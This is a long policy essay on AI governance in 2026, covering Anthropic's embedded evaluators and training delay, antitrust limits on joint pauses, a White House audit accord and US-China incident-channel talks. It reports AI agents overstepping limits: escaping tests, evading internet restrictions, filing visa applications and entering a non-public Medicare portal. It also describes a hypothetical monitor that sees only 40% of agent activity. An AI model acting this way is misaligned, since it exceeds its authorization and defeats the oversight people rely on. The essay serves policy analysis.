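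Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei asked for mandatory evaluators in the same essay, and in November he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The two disagree about who should design the rules. Karpf doesn't want AI companies to shape them at all, and he cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could already be far more aggressive in holding the companies liable for harm.

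Six people is also a very small team. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the six will spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Even a large team can look in the wrong place. In 2012, about 110 government examiners worked inside the bank JPMorgan Chase, but none worked in the unit whose London traders lost more than $6 billion that year.

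Mowshowitz called the original commitment excellent, but he now thinks it has "not entirely survived contact with reality", because the companies have intellectual property to hide even when they mean well. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 also supports his doubts about checks without enforcement. The bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve when it collapsed. They had found many of its problems but failed to make it fix them in time.

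Evaluators can be useful before anyone gives them power, because regulators, courts and customers can act on what they publish. In October and November, METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questions the company's methods but agrees that the risk is low. The arrangement would face a stronger test if METR concluded that a risk was high and Anthropic disagreed.

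### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic has also begun to slow down. At the end of November, Amodei announced that it had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. The company wants to use the time to protect the model's weights better and improve its behavior, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

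Mynavi News describes several other changes. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. It now requires its most sensitive models to run on computers that few employees can access. It is also revising its training data and exercises to remove material that might teach a model to behave badly. Smaller research projects continue during the delay.

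Anthropic's 14-day trial of the proposed waiting period restricts only research on making the next model more capable. Employees may use the new model for security and safety work once the company judges it safe for internal use. The trial should show whether the rule can work, and in particular whether anyone can reliably separate safety research from capabilities research.

Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has also suspended general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. But it had already released two, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Customers will therefore notice little for a while, and the delay to pretraining affects a model they would not have seen for months anyway.

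More fundamentally, Mowshowitz thinks none of this is enough. Amodei believes that leading by example starts a "race to the top", in which other companies copy good safety practices to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and he says those companies then usually take an interest. OpenAI's quick promise on embedded evaluators is some evidence that this works. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to build more powerful AI, which pushes its rivals to do the same, and that even the industry's best safety standard can be "woefully inadequate".

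### Competition law

One company can delay its own model, but if several agree to do so, they may break the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to keep new products off the market for three months, customers who wanted those products could claim that the agreement was an unreasonable restraint.

A concern for safety is a weak defense against an antitrust charge. The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that competitors can't justify such a rule by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Courts have good reason to be strict, because they can't easily tell whether companies that agree to slow a technology down are protecting the public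 or only themselves. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case.

Companies take much less legal risk when they publish safety research, develop common tests or lobby together for a law. If Anthropic adopts a 60-day wait and OpenAI independently decides to copy it, they have made no agreement. It would be riskier for the two chief executives to agree on 60 days in private, and even a public offer to slow down if a rival does the same might attract an investigation.

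Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The Justice Department could state in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a particular agreement, though that wouldn't stop a customer from suing. Congress could grant an exemption or impose the waiting period on every company by law, so the companies wouldn't need an agreement.

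### The temptation to defect

Even a lawful agreement would face a prisoner's dilemma, because each company could gain by continuing while the others slowed down. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Meanwhile, Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, most recently on November 18.

Embedded evaluators would help slow the pace, because a company is more likely to wait if someone trustworthy can confirm that its rivals are waiting too. But the evaluators would have to compare companies without passing on their secrets. A rule against working at two companies at once would make that harder, since no single evaluator could see inside both. Evaluators also wouldn't solve the problem of a company that never joins.

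The best evidence that companies will defect comes from Anthropic. Since 2023, its safety policy had included a promise to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This excluded the situation in which a promise to pause is most valuable, when rivals are close behind.

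In June, Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Fortune (2026) reports that the company favored a pause only if several well-funded companies near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped on the same terms. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI said that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments should set the rules.

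Within three months, both companies had paused some of their work without any such agreement. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August, and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. In September it paused further work on its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters also relayed a report that month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. Anthropic suspended its outside cybersecurity evaluations over the summer and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

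So a company can stop alone despite competition. But most of these pauses lasted only weeks and followed accidents, when companies had selfish reasons to stop whatever their rivals did, because carrying on would have risked lawsuits, angry customers and another attack. Anthropic's current delay is better evidence for Amodei's view, since he says no safety or security incident prompted it. It is still only one company's delay, and the company has promised to reconsider in January.

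### Whether the motive is commercial

Amodei made his September appeal while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the company did so in November. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks he puts ambition ahead of his concern, because he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said of Anthropic's June appeal, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down" (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

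The timing doesn't prove much, but other evidence supports the suspicion. Before the share sale, Anthropic sent Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law and, according to its critic Nathan Calvin, made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei's November essay takes the opposite position on state law. The safety measures can also be good for business. To improve security, Anthropic is replacing other companies' software with programs it writes with Claude's help. When Amodei mentioned this in November, shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. Anthropic's own shares rose 5% that day, according to ot.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), so investors don't seem to have expected the delay to cost it much.

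In reply to Calvin, Amodei listed decisions that had lost the company money or goodwill. Anthropic delayed Claude Mythos Preview and quarreled with the Defense Department. It also supports export controls, refuses to sell to companies based in China, and filters biological questions so strictly that it turns away legitimate users. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions brought real losses, though he thinks Anthropic had little choice in some of them.

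A company can want both safety and profit, and in many of these cases the same decision served both. The two are more likely to conflict in January, when Anthropic's managers have to decide whether its security and its models' behavior have improved enough to start training. Google's newest models will already be on sale by then. METR's six evaluators can't overrule the managers, but they should be able to see what the managers knew.

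## The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI signed a joint promise that each company would have outsiders check its safety controls. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for that company, and the chief executives signed for the others. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document, including a page of signatures, which Trump posted on Truth Social. It creates no new legal duties. The document is titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" because Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

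### The four layers

The signatories first declare that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. They then commit to four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length.

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developers intend, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must keep models from hacking or entering computer systems "in unintended ways".
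2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Banks have a similar system, in which one group takes the risks, a second monitors them and auditors check both. The clause on hacking follows the summer's disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken out of tests. Because the controls apply during training, they should cover models that a company never intends to release, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. The list of areas doesn't include automated AI research, though its wording allows additions.

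The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that writing the four layers into law might make sense as the technology develops, but promised to carry them out whether or not they were required to.

### What the accord leaves open

The accord is too short to settle most of the questions that the Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act cover in dozens of pages. Officials and the companies met on December 3 and filled in some dates.

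| Question | Accord, September 29 | After the meeting of December 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies as an auditor? | Anyone "independent" and "external" | No change |
| What standard applies? | The controls must operate "as intended" | Companies set minimum internal standards |
| By when? | No dates | December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 |
| Who sees the audit report? | The board committee | No change |
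| What is the penalty for a breach? | None | None |
| Who can stop a release? | Nobody beyond the company's usual managers and directors | No change |

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government has appointed no common auditor and that there is no single testing method. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also lets a company choose an outsider who only tests the model or only examines how the company is run.

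The most important gap is in the audit standard. If an auditor checks only whether controls operate as intended, the result depends on what the company intended. Illinois has a similar problem, but companies there must publish their frameworks, so readers can at least see when a company has promised very little.

### One bad finding

Suppose one of the six companies hires an auditor who starts work in January 2027. The company's monitoring software is supposed to stop any AI agent that tries to leave its test network. In March the auditor finds that the software reads only about 40% of what the agents do, because reading everything would tie up thousands of chips. The company plans to release its next model in May.

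The engineers who run the software reply that it works as intended. The company's internal standard, which they helped write in January, calls for checking a sample. The internal team sides with the auditor and asks for full coverage, but that would take until September and use chips the company needs to prepare the release. The head of the team reports to the executive in charge of that release, who records the problem as "being fixed".

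The auditor puts the finding in her report. She has signed a confidentiality agreement, so she can't publish it or send it to the White House. She could resign, but she probably couldn't say why. In April the board committee reads the report. Its members have a duty to see that the company fixes the problem, but no deadline for doing so, and they approve a plan to reach full coverage by the end of the year. The model goes on sale in May, and in the fall the company hires a cheaper auditor.

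Nobody in this story has clearly broken the accord. The committee could have insisted on waiting if the company had given it that power. OpenAI said in 2024 that its board's safety committee could delay a release, but the accord doesn't require other companies to give their committees this power. Directors may also hesitate to overrule a founder who can replace them, as Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta because he controls a majority of shareholder votes.

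The report could still matter later, because it proves that the directors knew. Boeing's shareholders sued its directors over their oversight of the 737 MAX's safety, and the case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. A director who remembers that case might ask harder questions in April. But the threat of a lawsuit works best on directors who expect an accident, and directors who don't expect one are the most likely to approve a weak plan.

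### The case for self-policing

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. He rejects further regulation because he thinks it would hinder the United States in competing with China, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. In a June fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House also called President Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful" and complained that the states had created an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime".

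A better argument for the accord is that it can work faster than legislation. The six companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, a year before Illinois will require them, and Congress has not required them at all. A company can also change its controls within days of an incident. A year or two of voluntary audits might show lawmakers which checks are worth requiring. Zuckerberg called the commitments a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in each company's technology.

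The argument that binding rules would help China catch up applies poorly to this accord. The signatories say they will carry out the four layers anyway. If they mean it, a law requiring the same layers would cost them little more than they already plan to spend, and it would be very unlikely to erase their lead over Chinese developers. The law would add penalties and lawsuits, and the administration may fear that Congress or a later president would add stricter duties. Those concerns are a reason to write a narrow law, but they do not support the claim that any binding rule would slow the industry down.

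Critics object that a voluntary promise binds only the companies that make it, and only for as long as they choose to keep it. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign. The signatories refer to companies "training and deploying" frontier models, and in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Crowell & Moring doubts that the much larger number of companies that deploy others' models will follow. The accord also does little about the prisoner's dilemma, because a company's rivals may never find out if it spends less on monitoring than they do. Even Amodei, who signed the accord, wants binding rules as well.

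Critics also object to secrecy, including in the government's own reviews. Trump's June order set up a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish the framework for those reviews, arguing that Congress needs to see it while writing its own rules and that the public must be able to scrutinize the government's oversight. If both the official reviews and the accord's audits stay confidential, voters will have to trust them without being able to examine either.

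A broken promise might have legal consequences even without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had misled users about their privacy. But proving that a company's controls were not "robust" would be much harder than proving that it had shared data it promised to keep private.

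### What happened to earlier promises

Biden's White House tried the same approach in 2023. Seven companies made eight promises that July, eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in 2024. The promises included having internal and external testers attack their models before release, protecting the models' weights, and publishing reports on what new models could and couldn't do. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia signed both the 2023 commitments and the 2026 accord.

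*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) graded all 16 companies on the eight promises, using a detailed scoring guide and public evidence that each company had kept them. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, and the average was a little over half. The six highest scorers, each with at least 60%, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

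A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promises. The researchers could grade only what companies had disclosed, and a company has good reasons to withhold security details that could help attackers. Apple had also signed a year later than the others. The more damaging finding is that two years after the first promises, outsiders often couldn't tell whether the companies had kept them. The researchers blamed vague wording and the lack of any mechanism to monitor the companies or inform the public. The 2026 accord partly fixes this, because an outside auditor will know what a company has done. But its wording is no more precise, and unless the audit findings are published, the public may learn as little as before.

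Clearer promises were easier for critics to check. Google had promised safety reports on significant new releases, but it opened its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public in March 2025 without one, calling the release experimental. Critics noticed the missing report and complained loudly, and Google published a first, brief report about three weeks after the release.

Older industries show when self-policing is likely to work. American chemical companies launched a safety program called Responsible Care in 1988, after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. At first, the program had no outside audits or real penalties. The researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox reported in 2000 that its members were reducing their pollution more slowly than chemical companies that hadn't joined.

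Nuclear power companies did better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up an institute that inspects every American plant and presents a comparison of the results to the companies' chief executives. Insurers use its ratings, which gives badly run plants a financial reason to improve. Even so, the institute's inspectors criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The plant changed its management only after the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission found operators asleep on duty and shut the plant down in 1987. The AI companies have promised to set up inspections, but there is no equivalent of the commission to back up the inspectors.

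### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

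Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted its charter at a meeting on October 15, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. At the meeting, members also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cyberattacks, biological risks and "model control and accountability". They discussed no new laws or rules.

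Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for companies to give the government early warning of hacks, breaches and jailbreaks (users getting around a model's safeguards). Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", but did not say how they would respond. The Force itself cannot fine a company or stop a model, although Ferguson's commission can investigate and sue.

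The Force could make the accord firmer without a large new agency. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, suggests letting the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Clayton used to oversee the best-known American example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine them or expel them from the business. It has that power because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. An AI version without compulsory membership would be much weaker, since any company it threatened to expel could leave.

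### The December deadlines

At the December 3 meeting, the six companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They must also announce by then how they will put their internal controls in place, and they must have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI, took part in its place. The original accord had neither firm deadlines nor clear consequences for noncompliance, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). The companies now have deadlines but still face no stated consequences for missing them.

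Awkwardly, the companies have to hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards they will be audited against. They have agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and have stressed the need for auditing standards, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). If the forum writes those standards, the audited companies will largely decide what counts as passing. Regular meetings under the accord could also give plaintiffs more material for antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

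As of early December 2026, the White House has named no auditors under the accord. METR's arrangement with Anthropic would probably count as an independent evaluation, though it began separately from the accord. The administration has not moved to write the accord into law, and the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same ideas, is stalled in Congress. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to work with Clayton's. Part of its job is to advise on proposals that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", as Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains.

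The board committees, which are supposed to make sure companies act on bad findings, have the loosest deadline. The White House said only that each company "will aim" to have its committee meet by January 31.

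## The official talks between Washington and Beijing

The White House accord covers six American companies and no Chinese ones. American and Chinese officials have discussed AI directly since 2024, and by early December 2026 they had agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Their presidents have also endorsed human control over nuclear weapons and, according to an American account, over major military operations. None of these agreements limits what companies in either country may build.

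### From Geneva to Beijing

Officials from the two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, as Presidents Biden and Xi had arranged six months earlier. A Chinese radio report carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2024) described the exchanges on technological risks and global governance as constructive. China also objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, and the United States objected to China's misuse of AI. The delegations issued no joint statement and never held a second round.

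The presidents went further in Lima that November. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. Neither country was known to be planning to hand that decision to a machine, so the promise was easy to make, but it was still sensible. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged a satellite warning of five American missiles to be false, whereas an automatic system that relied on the satellites would have passed the alarm on.

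The Lima promise covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A president might have ten minutes to make that decision and would depend on computer analysis of radar and satellite data. Neither government explained how it could show the other that it was keeping the promise.

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. During the visit, Bessent said the two sides would discuss "guardrails" and described the Chinese as "substantially behind us", according to The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026). The following week, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI (The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*). The White House had made no formal announcement by then, though Trump and Bessent had more or less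 confirmed the plan in interviews, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

In July, Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American side in September and that China was still deciding which ministries to involve. China eventually chose He Lifeng, the vice premier who runs its trade negotiations with the United States.

### The two texts of September

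He and Bessent held the first session during trade consultations in New York and Washington between September 20 and 23. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, placed the dialogue under the two countries' existing mechanism for economic and trade talks. The American side proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

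In public, Trump was much less interested in an agreement. On September 24, the day of his main talks with Xi in Washington, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Hours later Xi stood beside him and said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Late on September 25 the White House published what the two sides had agreed, and China published its own version on September 26. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

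| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

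The White House also claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using its own.

The difference in names is harmless as long as the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. But the phrase used to mean a machine far more capable than any human, and an official could return to that meaning to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident. That definition would exclude serious accidents caused by less capable systems, such as an AI agent of ordinary ability shutting down a hospital. The two governments will need to agree on one definition before they rely on the channel.

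The texts otherwise match closely, and both require very little. A government could fulfill its part of the dialogue by sending a delegation to one meeting. The channel has no deadline, no named office and no definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would be serious enough to report, or what a report would contain.

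### The Shenzhen meeting

Bessent raised expectations on November 10 by saying the two sides would exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He had earlier mentioned joint protocols for AI agents that nobody can control, and for keeping cyber and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

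Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control. The account does not mention weapons or the armed forces in connection with AI.

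Bessent made the military agreement public the next day in a television interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him calling it one of the main achievements of the trip. But VOA reported that no written statement from the talks mentions it, so the only public source for what the two presidents agreed is Bessent's recollection as a participant.

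Bessent also gave more than one version. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first rule would require a person to take part whenever a drone selected a target, while the second would let a general order an attack and then leave a thousand drones to choose their own targets for a week. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have yet to decide which operations count as major or explain how anyone would monitor compliance.

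Even a precise rule might change little if the human has no time to think. In March 2003 the computer of an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. Its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both airmen. A human was involved in that decision, as Bessent's rule would require. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies. He fears that commanders under wartime pressure will rely on the machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions must stay with people.

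On November 20, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a clear change from September, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. About a week before the end of November, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for November 27 and were preparing it through the trade mechanism. As of early December, there is no reliable public account of the meeting or who attended. The presidents' hour of talks in Shenzhen should not count as the November round, because the dialogue is meant to let officials discuss risks in far more detail than two heads of state can.

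Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. That would be an obvious occasion to publish the guardrails or to put the military understanding in writing, but neither government has promised either.

### What an incident channel needs

An incident channel is useful because an accident can look like an attack. On June 8, 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson sent aircraft toward the ship and used the Washington-Moscow hotline to tell Soviet leaders why, so that they would not think the United States was joining the war. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, its traffic would look much like an American military hacker's, and a prompt explanation might prevent retaliation.

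The hotline was fairly simple to design because Johnson already knew about his own aircraft, but a government may not know what a private company's AI agents are doing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring their large AI companies to report serious incidents. In the United States, state laws require some reports and the Pentagon's technology chief is building a federal early-warning system, but Congress has not passed a general reporting requirement for frontier developers. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but those rules suit the victim of a break-in better than a developer whose agent has broken into somebody else's network.

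The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold would give earlier warning, but officials who receive frequent trivial notices will soon stop reading them carefully. A high threshold would reduce the number of trivial notices, but the first notice might arrive only after people have died.

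Nuclear accidents are easier to define because anyone with the right instrument can measure radiation. The Soviet Union said nothing about the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl until Swedish technicians detected the fallout two days later. Within five months, governments had agreed on a convention requiring a country to notify others when an accident may send a significant amount of radiation across a border. No instrument measures how close an AI agent came to causing a disaster, so the negotiators would have to describe reportable behavior in words.

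Someone also has to receive and understand the message. Triolo suggests giving this job to dedicated technical staff in existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. They would need to work around the clock, share a format for reports and be able to reach senior officials quickly. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says an incident affecting nuclear command systems should be reported to the two leaders almost immediately. Operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline tested it every hour, partly to find any faults before a crisis.

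A report would also contain information that the sender would prefer to keep secret. The receiving country needs to know which computers the agent entered and when, and it would also like to know how. The agent may have used an unknown security flaw, which the receiving country's hackers could then use against the sender. Triolo believes the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The sender could report the affected systems immediately and the flaw only after engineers on both sides have had time to repair it, but this would leave the victim exposed in the meantime.

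Finally, the two sides have to agree on what to do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, in an article summarized in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), argues that they lack both shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. At a minimum, the sender should stop the agent and keep its records, and the receiver should ask for an explanation before retaliating.

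### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how slow this process could be. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of the Australian government's Medicare statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The company learned of the access in August and reported it to the government in September.

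A channel between the US and China would not have helped Australia, which is not a party to it. It might have helped if the agent had entered a similar portal belonging to China's national health insurance agency.

In June the agency's technicians notice somebody exploring restricted parts of the site from American IP addresses. They tell China's security services, who have to guess whether this is a criminal, a spy or a mistake. The American government cannot help them, because nobody at OpenAI has noticed yet. OpenAI finds the problem in August. No federal AI law requires it to tell Washington, and the incident is probably too minor to fall under the state laws.

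When OpenAI reports the incident in September, American officials have to decide whether it meets the threshold for notifying China. It would meet Triolo's trigger, because an autonomous agent entered a restricted system, but probably not Chan's, because the agent did no serious damage. If the officials notify China, they give the dates, the addresses the agent used and the pages it opened, but leave out how OpenAI trained the model. They may also hesitate to explain how the agent got past the login page if the same method works on American government sites.

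The Chinese officials who read the message have to decide whether to believe it, because a spy agency caught inside the portal could also blame a runaway AI agent. OpenAI's records might help persuade them, but only if China trusts that nobody has edited the records. By then the Chinese security services have had three months to treat the intrusion as espionage, and perhaps to respond with an intrusion of their own.

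Even an instant hotline would have saved very little of those three months, because most of the delay came before any American official knew there was something to report. To shorten that delay, the companies would have to monitor their agents more closely and report what they find within days. A rule like Illinois's 72-hour deadline, with a broader definition of an incident, would have moved the warning from September to August.

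### How much the relationship can bear

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. He argues that China is behind the United States in AI but near enough to believe it can catch up, and that a country in that position is unlikely to accept limits. He still sees some value in talks, because they could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence between them.

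Other analysts also have modest hopes but are somewhat more optimistic about what could follow. Chan thinks cooperation might begin with sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November but thought a small agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic goal is for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what each can do at home to reduce them.

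Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing research institute tied to the Ministry of State Security, wants the two countries to agree on shared terms for AI risks before they negotiate red lines, meaning things that neither may do or allow its developers to do. Two governments can hardly promise to prevent something if they disagree about whether it has happened. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so one delegation might come to discuss runaway agents and the other political content or American chip restrictions. Even Anthropic's June framework and the Illinois Act differ on when a loss of control must be reported.

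But work on definitions can also take the place of harder decisions. In 2015, after several years of work under Chinese leadership, the five officially recognized nuclear powers published a glossary of 227 nuclear terms. The United States and China have not signed a nuclear arms control treaty since, and China's arsenal has more than doubled. The Lima promise shows that leaders can agree on a red line without defining every word, although its vagueness makes it hard to check. The two governments should probably define only the few events that the incident channel must cover, and do so now, because they have already promised to build the channel.

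The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column for the Chinese magazine Caixin, that the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's agenda for Shenzhen also included testing before release. But the American delegation would be in a weak position to ask for much on testing, since federal law does not require American developers to run such tests.

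### Political obstacles

Both governments may hesitate to admit that something has gone wrong. A notice that a leading company has lost control of its agents would embarrass the company and its government, and reveal to the other side what an unreleased model can do. The Soviet leadership kept quiet about Chernobyl while radiation was already drifting over Europe. An AI incident would often be easier to hide, because the country affected may have no way to trace the agent to its developer.

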